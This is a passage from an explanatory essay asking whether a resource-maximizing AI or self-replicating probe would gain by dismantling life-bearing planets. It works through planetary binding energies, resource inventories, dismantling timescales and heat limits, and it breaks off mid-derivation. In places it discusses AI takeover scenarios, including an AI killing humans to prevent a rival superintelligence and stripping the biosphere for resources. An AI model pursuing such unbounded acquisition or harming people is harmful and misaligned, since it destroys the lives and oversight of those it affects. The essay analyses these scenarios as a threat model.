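# Would a resource-maximizing AI gain by dismantling planets that bear life?

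## What is being weighed, and what would count as paying off?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and then industry, from material it finds on arrival. Suppose one reaches a star with one inhabited planet, several dead ones and a belt of asteroids. The AI that built the probe wants only more matter and energy. It places no value on the planet's living things and has no wish to harm them. Would it gain by taking their planet apart?

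Here, an inhabited planet means any rocky planet with life on it, whether it has only microbes or also has forests and cities.

In resource-maximizing expansion, an agent that values additional matter and energy for its own ends spreads through space and gives no weight to what already lives there. Olson (2015) models a similar process, "aggressive expansion", on the scale of the whole universe in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*. Olson's expanders push their frontier outwards at a large fraction of the speed of their own spacecraft, try to control as much local matter as they can, and then burn it for energy. Most of the motives Olson considers belong to civilizations with enormous projects, and such civilizations might make an exception for living planets. But Olson also considers an accident in which someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude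 goal, such as maximizing performance, and it has no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy.

An AI like that would be a superintelligence, meaning it would be far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including engineering. So we can fairly assume it can build whatever physics allows. Its limits are energy, time and its own goals.

### Where the question comes from

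Part of the question comes from the literature on interstellar probes, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) traces back to Ronald Bracewell, who proposed robotic messengers as an alternative to interstellar radio. Frank Tipler later argued that self-reproducing probes could explore the whole Galaxy, and concluded from their absence that no other intelligent beings exist. Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that unconstrained replicators could dangerously infect the Galaxy, and that an advanced civilization might refuse to build them. A resource-maximizing AI would be roughly like the replicators they feared, but it would replicate deliberately.

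According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, stories about civilizations that re-engineer their planetary systems for energy go back to the science fiction of the 1930s. The physicist Freeman Dyson put numbers on the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). He reasoned that matter and energy ultimately limit the growth of a technical species. For the Solar System, he counted Jupiter's mass as the accessible matter, leaving out Earth's, and the Sun's whole output as the accessible energy. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use about 800 years of that output and would make a shell around the Sun two or three metres thick, at twice Earth's distance.

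Later writers worked out the engineering in more detail. The best-known estimate, from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), is that automated machinery could take Mercury apart in about 31 years.

The dispute over AI is more recent. Some people who want faster AI development have argued that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The reply's main point is that a rich agent does not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a purpose it doesn't share.

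### What a star system has to offer

A star system offers light and matter. The Sun's luminosity, the total power it radiates, is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, note that a Sun-like star sustains this output for around ten billion years, and that all of humanity generates something like 10^13 watts. The usual proposal for catching starlight on this scale is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. Dyson's paper describes a shell, but Wright and colleagues point out that the structure need not be rigid or in one piece.

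Matter has two uses. The first is construction. Collectors, computers and more probes need heavy elements, meaning everything heavier than helium, including the silicon, oxygen and iron that make up most of a rocky planet. These elements are a small part of a star, and Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts them at 2 percent of the Sun. He expects self-replicating probes to seek out stars with at least a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements, since planets hardly form below that level.

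The second use is fuel. Every kilogram of matter has a rest-mass energy (its mass times the speed of light squared) of about 9 × 10^16 joules. *On Eating the Sun* treats this quantity as important for building computers, because the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy it contains, and nearly all of that energy is in its mass. Armstrong and Sandberg work with a fusion reaction that releases about 0.4 percent of its fuel's rest-mass energy and a fission reaction that releases about 0.09 percent. Olson supposes that advanced civilizations could release much more by feeding matter into microscopic black holes, but describes the estimates of how much they could burn, and how fast, as guesses. A planet is worth far more to an agent that can convert rock into energy than to one that can only use it as building material.

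These gains must be weighed against the energy needed to overcome a planet's gravity. The gravitational binding energy of a planet is the least energy needed to move all of its matter infinitely far apart against its own pull. For a ball of uniform density, it equals 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. Because mass is squared, a heavier planet takes more energy to dismantle in total, and also more per kilogram unless its radius is larger by the same proportion. Mercury's binding energy is 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in about 80 minutes.

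### Two tests

People who ask whether dismantling an inhabited planet would be "worth it" may mean either whether the planet is a noticeable share of all the resources the agent can reach, or whether dismantling it would bring any net gain.

Whether something is worth collecting depends on whether it brings in more than it costs to collect, not on its share of total income. For example, a property company might take in $50 million a year in rent and have a coin-operated dryer with $40 in it in one of its basements. The coins are less than a millionth of the company's income, but if emptying the dryer takes $5 of a caretaker's time, the company gains $35 by doing it. If the same dryer were in a mountain cabin that costs $60 to visit, the coins would be the same share of income, but the company would lose $20 by collecting them. A large share can also fail to justify the cost. An old office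 block that would sell for $5 million is worth a tenth of a year's income, but if removing the asbestos costs $6 million, the company should leave it standing.

So a planet's small size doesn't by itself determine whether dismantling it would yield a net gain. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay about an AI wholly indifferent to humans, makes this point about the energy in living things. It argues that such an AI would care whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract, and that the Sun's far greater energy is irrelevant because the AI can harvest both. One reader commented that the discussion needed numbers, and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. These positions are compatible, since a net gain can be a tiny share of the total. They disagree about what an AI would do about a gain that small,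 which even a very faint preference for leaving people alone could outweigh.

The share also matters because some losses from dismantling a planet grow with the size of the agent's whole enterprise. If the job delayed expansion everywhere by even a short time, the agent would lose a fraction of everything it could ever reach, while gaining one planet. The smaller the share, the more easily such a loss could outweigh the gain.

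### Net gain in words

The second test needs a fuller statement. In words:

The net gain from dismantling a planet is the value of its material plus the value of the light it blocks, minus the energy spent lifting the material, the value lost to delay and to tying up equipment, and whatever the intact planet is worth to the agent.

Every term in the comparison has to be measured in the same unit, which is value to the agent. Joules can't measure every term, because the agent may value a joule today differently from a joule in a thousand years. It may also value a kilogram of iron differently once it has all the iron it can use.

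Dismantling a planet would gain an agent little light, and possibly none. By MIRI's figure, Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. Dismantling adds that light only if the planet would otherwise block it from collectors farther out. Collectors orbiting closer to the star can take the light without dismantling the planet.

Lifting a planet's material away takes at least the planet's binding energy, and real machinery will use more. Delay and equipment are opportunity costs, because a machine mining the inhabited planet can't mine an asteroid, where the same effort might bring in more. These two terms change with time. Early on, when machines are few and easy material is plentiful, the net gain from a large planet could well be negative. Once the asteroids and small moons are gone and there is no better use for the machines, the same planet may yield a net gain. An agent that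 passes it over in the first century may therefore still dismantle it later.

The last term is the value of the planet left as it is. A resource-maximizing agent gives no weight to life as such, but it could still have a use for an intact planet, perhaps as an object of study, or because some other power would offer it resources to keep the planet whole. This value can vary widely with the agent's goal. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposes sending such probes to every star in the Galaxy to learn what is there. The machinery is much the same as a maximizer's, but life is one of the main things Barlow hopes to find, so a living planet would be a goal of the trip rather than raw material. On reaching a system with complex life, the probes would report home and await instructions, and in one version of the plan they would do nothing else.

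### The planet an AI starts on, and the planet it finds

Earth and the Sun have to serve as the worked example because Earth is the only known inhabited planet. Most of the AI dispute is also about Earth. But the example is misleading in one respect about what a probe would do at a distant star, because an AI built on Earth starts at the bottom of the inhabited planet's gravity well, while a probe would arrive from space.

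That changes several terms at once. The first mines, power stations and factories such an AI could use are already on Earth, and anything it sends to space must first escape Earth's gravity. Earth may therefore be its easiest source of material for a while, even if it would prefer asteroids. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that the prospect of a rival would give the AI a reason to get rid of them, whatever the planet's material is worth. In the formula, the intact planet would then have a negative value to the AI, for a reason that would not apply to a planet with only microbes.

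A probe that arrives from outside a planetary system can choose where to start, and people who have studied probe design mostly have it start somewhere small. Armstrong and Sandberg, whose model replicator weighs 30 grams, treat an asteroid as the most generally available place to land. Barlow's probes are far heavier, at around 10^10 kilograms each with fuel, and Barlow suggests building the factory on the moons of an outer planet. Ten thousand of these probes would weigh 10^14 kilograms, less than Halley's Comet, and Barlow estimates that the whole operation would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets. Ellery likewise finds that a planetary system holds far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, and expects the probe to move on instead of filling up the system.

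Barlow and Ellery's probes are explorers, which need little more from a system once they have surveyed it and sent copies onward. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators are colonizers. After landing, they take planets apart to build a Dyson swarm, and they launch probes at the galaxy's other stars. A maximizer would also keep collecting resources, but it wouldn't need the inhabited planet to get started. Lifting material out of a deep gravity well takes a lot of energy, so it could put that off until it had plenty.

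### Leaving the planet whole is not the same as sparing it

The formula concerns a planet's matter, but a planet's life can be destroyed while most of its matter stays in place. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an online essay that tries to estimate how many people would die if AIs seized power, lists several ways industrial growth could kill everyone, including disassembling the Earth, boiling the oceans, and stripping the biosphere for energy and material. The oceans make up about one part in 4,000 of Earth's mass, so the planet could lose them and all its life and still be almost whole. An AI could also kill life on Earth from a distance. If it enclosed the Sun and left no gap for light to reach Earth, the surface would freeze.

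Some of a planet's inhabitants could also outlast the planet. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping humans alive might still boil the oceans, but keep the people in a shelter or scan their brains and run them as software.

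## How much of a star system's matter and energy is in its inhabited planet?

The answer depends on what the agent counts. Earth has a tiny fraction of the Sun's mass and receives a tiny fraction of its light, but it makes up nearly half the mass of the Solar System's solid bodies.

### Mass and light

Earth has a mass of about 6.0 × 10^24 kilograms and the Sun about 2.0 × 10^30, so Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's. Including the other planets barely changes Earth's share of the total, because all eight together have the mass of 447 Earths, or 0.13 percent of the Sun's mass. Jupiter accounts for 318 of those 447. Rest-mass energy is proportional to mass, so Earth's share of that energy is the same as its share of the mass.

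Its share of the light is far smaller, and follows from geometry. Picture a sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius *a* equal to Earth's distance. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, spread evenly over an area of 4πa². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area πR². The fraction it intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πa² = R² / 4a².

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, some 9,000 times the rate at which humanity uses energy (roughly 2 × 10^13 watts), but only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. That fraction, 4.5 × 10^-10, is the figure MIRI uses, and it follows from Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun of 149.6 million kilometres.

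The Sun is heavier and brighter than most stars, so Earth's shares of its system's mass and light are lower than they would be in a typical system. *Microlensing Constraints on the Stellar and Planetary Mass Functions* (Yee and Kenyon, 2025) uses a standard count of stars in which about three quarters are red dwarfs, which have less than 0.6 of the Sun's mass. Suppose an Earth-sized planet orbits a small red dwarf of 0.1 solar masses at 0.03 astronomical units (AU), or 3% of Earth's distance from the Sun. Its share of the star's mass is ten times Earth's share of the Sun's, or 3 × 10^-5. Its share of the light is about 1,100 times Earth's (1/0.03²), or 5 × 10^-7.

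The star's brightness doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how close a planet must orbit to get as much light as Earth does. Among Earth-sized planets that get that much light, the share of the star's light each intercepts is inversely proportional to the star's luminosity. A planet this close in gets as much light as Earth only if its star is about 1,100 times dimmer than the Sun, and even then it intercepts only one part in two million of the star's light.

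### The living layer

An agent could also want the planet's life for its material or energy, but life contains far less of either than the planet does. By the usual estimate, all living things on Earth contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants. Carbon is roughly half of their dry weight, so with water included they weigh roughly two trillion tonnes. That is about one three-billionth of Earth's mass, or the mass of a single stony asteroid about 11 kilometres across.

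Dry plant matter releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns. Burning the whole biosphere would yield roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, an amount the Sun radiates in about 50 microseconds.

*But why would the AI kill us?* offers a more generous-sounding comparison: burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre. Its author warns that the number comes from memory and that the calculation is years old. It turns out to be right for some square metres and wrong for the average one:

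- Over Earth's whole surface, the biosphere's energy comes to about 39 million joules per square metre. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over day, night and all latitudes, brings 29 million joules per square metre per day. Burning everything is worth about 1.3 days of sunlight.
- Nearly all the biomass is on land, where the average is about 135 million joules per square metre. Only about half the sunlight reaches the ground. Measured there, burning is worth about eight days, and several times more in a dense forest.
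- A panel in space at Earth's distance, always facing the Sun, collects 118 million joules per square metre per day. It would match the average square metre of land in a little over a day.

Ten days of sunlight is a fair figure for the energy stored in living things on land with plants, but it is seven or eight times too high for the planet as a whole. Burning the biosphere would also release that energy only once, while sunlight arrives continuously.

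The same energy looks more useful to an AI that has not yet left Earth, because 2 × 10^22 joules would last a little over thirty years at the rate humanity uses energy. That would help a young industry with few solar collectors, but it is trivial for one that already surrounds its star. An agent able to release rest-mass energy could get about five days of solar output from the biosphere's two trillion tonnes, but the same mass of rock would yield just as much.

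### Matter outside planetary systems

An agent that spreads between stars can also draw on matter that belongs to no star. In *The Cosmic Energy Inventory* (2004), Fukugita and Peebles estimated the share of the universe's energy in each known form. Dark energy and dark matter make up 95.4 percent, and nobody knows how to use either. Ordinary matter makes up 4.5 percent, and about 90 percent of that is thin plasma between the galaxies.

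Fukugita and Peebles estimated that planets make up about 10^-6 of the universe's total mass and energy, or one part in 45,000 of its ordinary matter. Astronomers had detected Jupiter-like planets around 6.5 percent of nearby stars and expected to find about as many again on wider orbits, so Fukugita and Peebles assumed that 13 percent of stars have one Jupiter each. They ignored smaller planets and hoped the result was within a factor of ten.

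Lamza (2024), in *Chemical Complexity and Prevalence of Life in the Universe*, considers this figure too low because later surveys found that most stars have planets. He estimates that planetary systems make up about 0.01 percent of ordinary matter, between four and five times the older figure. He bases this partly on the Solar System, which he treats as typical and which has 0.14 percent of its mass outside the Sun. He also uses the discs of gas and dust around young stars, which typically hold 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the star's mass and lose some of it before the planets settle. Treating the Solar System as typical probably overstates the total, since nearly all of that 0.14 percent is giant planets, which are rare around red dwarfs. Lamza puts the rocky part of planetary systems at 0.000044 percent of ordinary matter.

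That rocky part includes every lifeless planet. Nobody knows what fraction of it is inhabited, and an agent's total loss from sparing inhabited planets depends heavily on that fraction. The shares worked out above would hold roughly across the Galaxy if every star had one Earth, and they shrink in proportion if such planets are rarer. Lamza estimates an upper bound of between 1.6 and 13,000 places with life in a galaxy like the Milky Way. Even 13,000 Earths would together have only about a twenty-fifth of the Sun's mass, in a galaxy of at least a hundred billion stars.

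This bound deserves little weight, though, because it assumes that a curve keeps its shape well beyond the data. Lamza fits the curve to nine kinds of cosmic environment, comparing how much matter each contains with how many types of molecule astronomers and chemists have found there. The richest of the nine has 283 types, and he extends the curve to between 511 and 911, his guesses at what the simplest life needs.

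#### Gas and dust

Interstellar gas is far more plentiful than planets. Fukugita and Peebles put the neutral gas in galaxies at 1.7 percent of ordinary matter, and Lamza cites about five billion solar masses of interstellar matter in the Milky Way. Most of it is hydrogen and helium, which are useful as fuel but poor as building material.

The building material between the stars is in dust. More than 90 percent of interstellar silicon is in solid grains, made mostly of minerals also found in rock. Fukugita and Peebles thought in 2004 that dust probably outweighs planets, while Lamza estimates that it has half the mass of planetary systems. The 2004 figures imply roughly 150 Earth masses of dust per star, within a factor of two.

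Interstellar matter is hard to collect because it is spread so thinly. Gas in the Sun's part of the Galaxy has a typical density of one atom per cubic centimetre. To gather one Earth mass of it, an agent would have to clear a cube about 9,000 AU on a side, or about 300 times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Dust is at most about a hundredth as dense as the gas, so collecting an Earth mass of dust would require a cube at least about two thirds of a light-year on a side.

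If the agent drove a scoop as wide as Earth through the gas at a tenth of the speed of light, it would collect about nine kilograms per second. Collecting an Earth mass would take around 2 × 10^16 years, more than a million times the age of the universe. A wider scoop would collect gas faster, but it would not reduce the energy needed per kilogram. The gas is nearly at rest, and accelerating each kilogram to the scoop's speed takes at least 4.5 × 10^14 joules, more than that kilogram would release in the fusion reaction that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. A slower scoop would use less energy per kilogram but take even longer.

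Denser clouds would be easier to harvest, but by Lamza's figures, about half of the interstellar gas lies outside clouds. Stars and planets are more attractive sources because gravity has already gathered their matter.

#### Free-floating planets

Some matter is also in planets that orbit no star, most of which were probably thrown out of the systems where they formed. They are too dark to see directly, so astronomers detect them through microlensing. When a planet passes in front of a distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter. The duration of this brightening is proportional to the square root of the planet's mass, and is typically a few hours for a planet of five Earth masses.

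Sumi, Koshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Free-Floating Planet Mass Function from MOA-II 9-Year Survey Towards the Galactic Bulge*, analysed nine years of observations from a telescope in New Zealand. Of the 3,535 microlensing events in their strictest sample, only ten had a timescale of less than a day. From these they infer about 21 free-floating planets per star, with a combined mass of 80 Earths. Because so few events were this short, the estimates are very uncertain, and the mass could be from 33 to 153 Earths and the number of planets from 8 to 44.

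Guo, Ida and Ogihara (2025), in *Formation of Free-Floating Planets via Ejection*, get a much lower figure from simulations of planets forming around 3,000 single stars and then scattering one another. Their model predicts 1.2 ejected planets per star, with a total mass of about 18 Earths, which is below the observed range. Most of the ejected planets are Neptune-like rather than giants, and come from wide orbits, where the star's gravity is weak.

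Part of the gap may arise because Guo and colleagues' model leaves out close pairs of stars. Coleman and DeRocco (2025), in *Predicting the Galactic population of free-floating planets from realistic initial conditions*, simulated planets around such pairs and concluded that the pairs probably eject most of the free-floating planets heavier than Earth. The observed figure may also be too high. Yee and Kenyon point out that microlensing usually can't rule out a host star more than about 10 AU away, so some planets counted as free-floating may still be in orbit. They also note that an independent count from a Korean telescope network is 1.5 to 2 times lower.

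Coleman and DeRocco also think existing extrapolations may greatly overstate the number of planets smaller than Earth. This would affect the total mass much less than the number of planets. In the distribution that Sumi and colleagues fit, each tenfold range of planet mass contributes about the same total mass, so planets below one Earth mass make up only about a tenth of the 80. About two thirds is in planets of more than ten Earth masses, many of which would have thick envelopes of gas.

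Whichever figure is closer, the free-floating planets have at least ten or so times the mass of one Earth per star. In their cosmic inventory, Fukugita and Peebles had allowed for escaped planets at only about 7 percent of the mass of those still in orbit, whereas Sumi and colleagues find the two totals to be of the same order. The drawback for an expanding agent is that these planets have no star. A probe would have to find one in the dark, then either use power it had brought or get power from the planet's matter.

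### The rock within reach

The inhabited planet holds very little of its system's mass and intercepts very little of its star's light. Its share of the heavy elements is larger, because most of the Solar System's mass is hydrogen and helium. Dyson, for instance, counted all of Jupiter as accessible matter, but these two gases make up 86 to 94 percent of it.

The Sun holds more heavy elements than any other body in the solar system. Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, reviewed the measurements and recommend a figure of 1.40 ± 0.06 percent of the mass of the Sun's outer layers. The proportion in the Sun as a whole is higher, because some of the heavier atoms have sunk towards the interior over 4.56 billion years. *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025) explains that the surface now has a lower proportion of heavy elements than the cloud from which the Sun and planets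 formed. Amarsi and Grevesse put the original proportion at 1.49 percent, which is probably closer to the Sun's average today. As shares of the Sun's total mass, the two percentages correspond to about 4,700 and 5,000 Earth masses.

Astronomers still disagree about these numbers. A rival compilation from 2025 gives 1.60 percent for the surface, and its higher estimate for oxygen accounts for nearly half the difference. Models of the Sun's interior built with the lower values fail to match the way sound waves travel through it, although Amarsi and Grevesse doubt that the composition is to blame. These disagreements change the result by at most about a third. Much of the material is oxygen and carbon. By Amarsi and Grevesse's abundances, iron, magnesium and silicon together come to about 800 Earth masses, all mixed into hot gas in the deepest gravity well in the system.

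Researchers can't sample the interiors of the giant planets, so they infer the composition from each planet's gravity and from how hydrogen behaves under very high pressure. *Interior and Evolution of the Giant Planets* (2023) gives 18 to 45 Earth masses of heavy elements for Jupiter, 11 to 13 for Uranus and 13 to 15 for Neptune. Jupiter's figure is the least certain. *Giant Planets from the Inside-Out* (2022) reports that estimates for it range from 8 to 46 and that measurements by the Juno spacecraft have not narrowed this range. For Saturn, both reviews give about 19, but *Saturn's Formation at the Carbon Dioxide Iceline* (Aguichine, Mousis and Canup, 2026) adopts a wider range of 16.5 to 26.

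In Jupiter and Saturn, much of the heavy material seems to be dissolved in hydrogen, in a "dilute core" that extends perhaps halfway to the surface in Jupiter and 60 percent of the way in Saturn. An agent would have to process huge amounts of gas to mine it. In Uranus and Neptune, heavy elements make up more than 80 percent of the mass, but an unknown part of that is water and other ices.

*Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018) estimates the mass of the small bodies in both belts from their pull on planets and spacecraft, using more than 800,000 observations. The asteroid belt has 0.0004 Earth masses. The Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has about 0.02, a fifth of the value Fukugita and Peebles used. The table lists the full inventory.

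| Body | Total mass (Earth = 1) | Heavy elements (Earth masses) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 333,000 | about 4,700–5,000 |
| Jupiter | 318 | 18–45 |
| Saturn | 95 | 16.5–26 |
| Neptune | 17 | 13–15 |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 11–13 |
| **Earth** | **1** | **1** |
| Venus | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mars | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Six largest moons of the giant planets | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Kuiper belt | 0.02 | 0.02 |
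| The Moon | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Main asteroid belt | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Earth's share of the heavy elements depends on which bodies the agent can mine. If it can mine the Sun, Earth is about 0.02 percent of the supply. If it can mine the giant planets but not the Sun, Earth is between 1 and 1.7 percent. If it can mine only solid bodies, the supply is about 2.1 Earth masses and Earth is 48 percent of it. Earth's share of the rock alone is slightly higher, since the outer moons and the Kuiper belt contain a lot of ice.

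Guo and colleagues note that low-mass stars rarely have gas giants, so an agent around a red dwarf might have to go straight from mining small rocky worlds to mining the star. A star of 0.1 solar masses with the Sun's composition would contain about 500 Earth masses of heavy elements.

The small bodies are the easiest to take apart because their gravity is weak, but they contain little matter. Earth has 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt. All the moons, the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt together come to about an eighth of an Earth mass, and Mercury and Mars add another sixth. Most of the other solid matter is in Venus, which has about four-fifths of Earth's mass and no known life. An agent that used every solid body except Earth would have about 1.1 Earth masses. To get more within the Solar System, it would have to mine the giant planets, mine the Sun or take Earth apart.

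## How much energy and time does dismantling a planet take?

Taking Earth apart would mean lifting six trillion trillion kilograms of rock and iron out of Earth's gravity. An agent that already collects most of its star's light could easily supply the energy. It would be much harder to use that energy quickly without melting the machines that do the lifting.

### The energy to pull a planet apart

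The formula for the binding energy of a uniform ball, 3GM²/5R, comes from imagining an agent that peels the planet from the outside in and carries each layer so far away that it never falls back. Suppose the planet has the same density ρ all the way through. Once the agent has peeled it down to radius *r*, the remaining ball has mass *m* = (4/3)πρr³. The next layer, of thickness *dr*, has mass 4πr²ρ *dr*. Carrying one kilogram from the ball's surface to infinity takes Gm/r joules, so the layer takes

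dU = (Gm/r) × 4πr²ρ dr = (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr.

Adding up all the layers from the centre to the full radius R gives

U = (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵ = 3GM²/5R,

where the last step uses M = (4/3)πρR³.

A planet twice as wide as another and equally dense contains eight times the material but takes 32 times the energy to dismantle. The outer layers take the most energy per kilogram to remove, because they come off first, while the planet's gravity is strongest. Removing the outer half of a planet's mass takes more than two thirds of the total energy.

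For Earth, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^32 joules. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* rounds this to 2 × 10^32, or a sixtieth of what the Sun produces in a year. Earth isn't uniform, and its dense iron core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10^32, which the Sun radiates in about a week.

| Body | Energy to lift 1 kg off the surface for good | Energy to dismantle the whole body | Time the Sun takes to radiate that much |
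|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 1,800 MJ | 2.1 × 10^36 J | 170 years |
| Earth | 63 MJ | 2.2 × 10^32 J | 6.8 days |
| Venus | 54 MJ | 1.6 × 10^32 J | 4.7 days |
| Mars | 13 MJ | 4.9 × 10^30 J | 3.5 hours |
| Mercury | 9 MJ | 1.8 × 10^30 J | 80 minutes |
| The Moon | 2.8 MJ | 1.2 × 10^29 J | 5.5 minutes |
| Ceres (the largest asteroid) | 0.13 MJ | 7.5 × 10^25 J | 0.2 seconds |

Dismantling Earth would be far harder for an AI that had not yet left it. The sunlight that falls on Earth would take about 40 million years to supply the binding energy. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) reports a calculation by Darol Froman of the Los Alamos laboratory about moving Earth to another star. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans (the heavy form of hydrogen that reactors burn most easily) would not even free Earth from the Sun, he found. It would release about 1.7 × 10^31 joules, less than a tenth of the binding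 energy. The oceans' ordinary hydrogen could release several hundred times the binding energy, but nobody knows how to build a reactor that burns it.

Jupiter is the hardest planet to dismantle. Dyson's figure of 800 years is nearly five times the one in the table. The difference may be partly because Dyson included the energy to rearrange the material, and partly because Jupiter's mass is more concentrated towards its centre than the formula assumes. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, notes only that Dyson's number is of the same order as Jupiter's binding energy. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) gives a looser limit of under 1,000 years for unbinding every atom in Jupiter and throwing it out of the Solar System.

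An agent might want to remove a planet regardless of what its material is worth. *Ground to Dust* (2025) discusses builders who remove planets because their gravity disturbs the orbits of a swarm's collectors. It points out that dismantling a planet takes less energy than ejecting it whole if the planet's escape velocity is lower than its orbital speed. Earth's escape velocity is 11 kilometres per second and its orbital speed is 30, so ejecting it would take about twelve times as much energy as dismantling it. Jupiter would take less energy to eject than to dismantle, but *Ground to Dust* estimates that ejecting it would take decades of solar output.

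#### The cost of one kilogram

For an agent choosing where to mine, the energy per kilogram matters more than the total. Lifting a kilogram off Earth for good takes about 63 megajoules, roughly the energy released by burning two litres of petrol. Because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, the average for the whole planet is three fifths of that, or 38 megajoules. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes a seventh as much energy as lifting one off Earth, and lifting one off the Moon takes less than a twentieth. On an asteroid ten kilometres across, it takes less than 20 joules.

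Refining the rock costs energy as well. Splitting a kilogram of quartz into silicon and oxygen takes at least 15 megajoules wherever the quartz comes from. On an asteroid, then, refining is nearly the whole cost, while on Earth lifting costs several times more than refining. (These figures leave out the energy needed to move material from one orbit around the Sun to another, which can matter a lot for the asteroid belt.)

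### Mercury in 31 years

The Sun could supply the energy to dismantle Mercury so quickly that the time the job takes depends mainly on how fast an agent can build collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg worked this out in a preprint of March 2013, drawing on unpublished work by Robert Bradbury. Their method is exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. They assume that machines can do all the work without people, and that:

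- a third of the sunlight that a collector intercepts reaches Mercury as usable power, after concentration, conversion and beaming
- the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface
- a tenth of the available energy goes into launching material, and the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing, or is lost
- turning launched material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years
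- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The model's speed comes from a loop. Launched material becomes collectors, the collectors beam power back to Mercury, and that power launches more material.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre. In the first turn of the loop, one square kilometre of panels supplies about 3 billion watts if the panels are also one-third efficient and never in shadow. A tenth of that power, at nine megajoules per kilogram, launches 34 kilograms per second, or about five million tonnes in five years. Half of this mass becomes collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses 3.9 kilograms of reflector per square metre, so the original square kilometre yields nearly 700 more.

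In the model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, but because growth is exponential, most of the mass is removed in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg note that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, because exponential growth makes up for a poor start. Starting with a tenth as many panels would add only two or three years.

Under the same assumptions, dismantling Earth would take roughly a century. Sunlight is weaker here and each kilogram takes seven times as much energy to launch, so the first square kilometre of panels would yield about 15 more instead of 700, which is still enough to keep the loop running.

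Carrigan is more doubtful about such speeds. He calls the low power available at the start a "bootstrap problem" and expects that turning a Jupiter-sized planet into a swarm would take much longer than 1,000 years. But he compares the project with cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which were built without self-copying machines. Such machinery could grow much faster, perhaps faster than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) praises their work as a striking example of exploratory engineering, but identifies only one similar public analysis with explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and finds that the system could double in size within weeks, compared with about eight months for Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors.

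Faster growth at the start would shorten the early phase, which takes decades, but it would not ease the heat problem, the main difficulty in the last few years.

### Getting rid of the heat

Every machine turns some of its power into waste heat. A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it or by ejecting hot material into space. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is in kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. Doubling the temperature therefore multiplies this maximum by sixteen.

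Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core could be a problem during the work, but they set no limit on the planet's surface temperature. In the last four years of their model, the machinery on Mercury would take in more than 10^23 watts on average, and a tenth of that would go into launching material. If most of the rest became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 12,000 K to radiate it, which is twice the temperature of the Sun's surface and too hot for any solid machine to survive.

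The online essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines this objection. It notes that iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K and boil at no more than about 3,000 K, and that the most heat-resistant solid, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts at around 4,000 K. It estimates that Mercury would reach its heat limit about two decades into the project, and that dismantling it would then take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

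#### How long Earth would take

Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. At 1,000 K (about 730°C), which is hot enough to boil off the oceans but leaves most rock solid, it would radiate 2.9 × 10^19 watts. If every joule spent on lifting leaves another joule of heat on the planet, the lifting power can't exceed that figure either, and supplying the 2.2 × 10^32 joules needed to dismantle the planet takes about 250,000 years. At 2,000 K it takes 15,000 years, and at 3,000 K about 3,000.

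These times are too short, because they assume that Earth keeps its full surface area throughout. As the planet shrinks, it has less surface to radiate from. The time to remove one layer is its share of the energy divided by the power the surface can radiate at that moment:

dt = dU / (4πr²σT⁴) = (4πGρ²/3σT⁴) r² dr.

Adding up the layers gives

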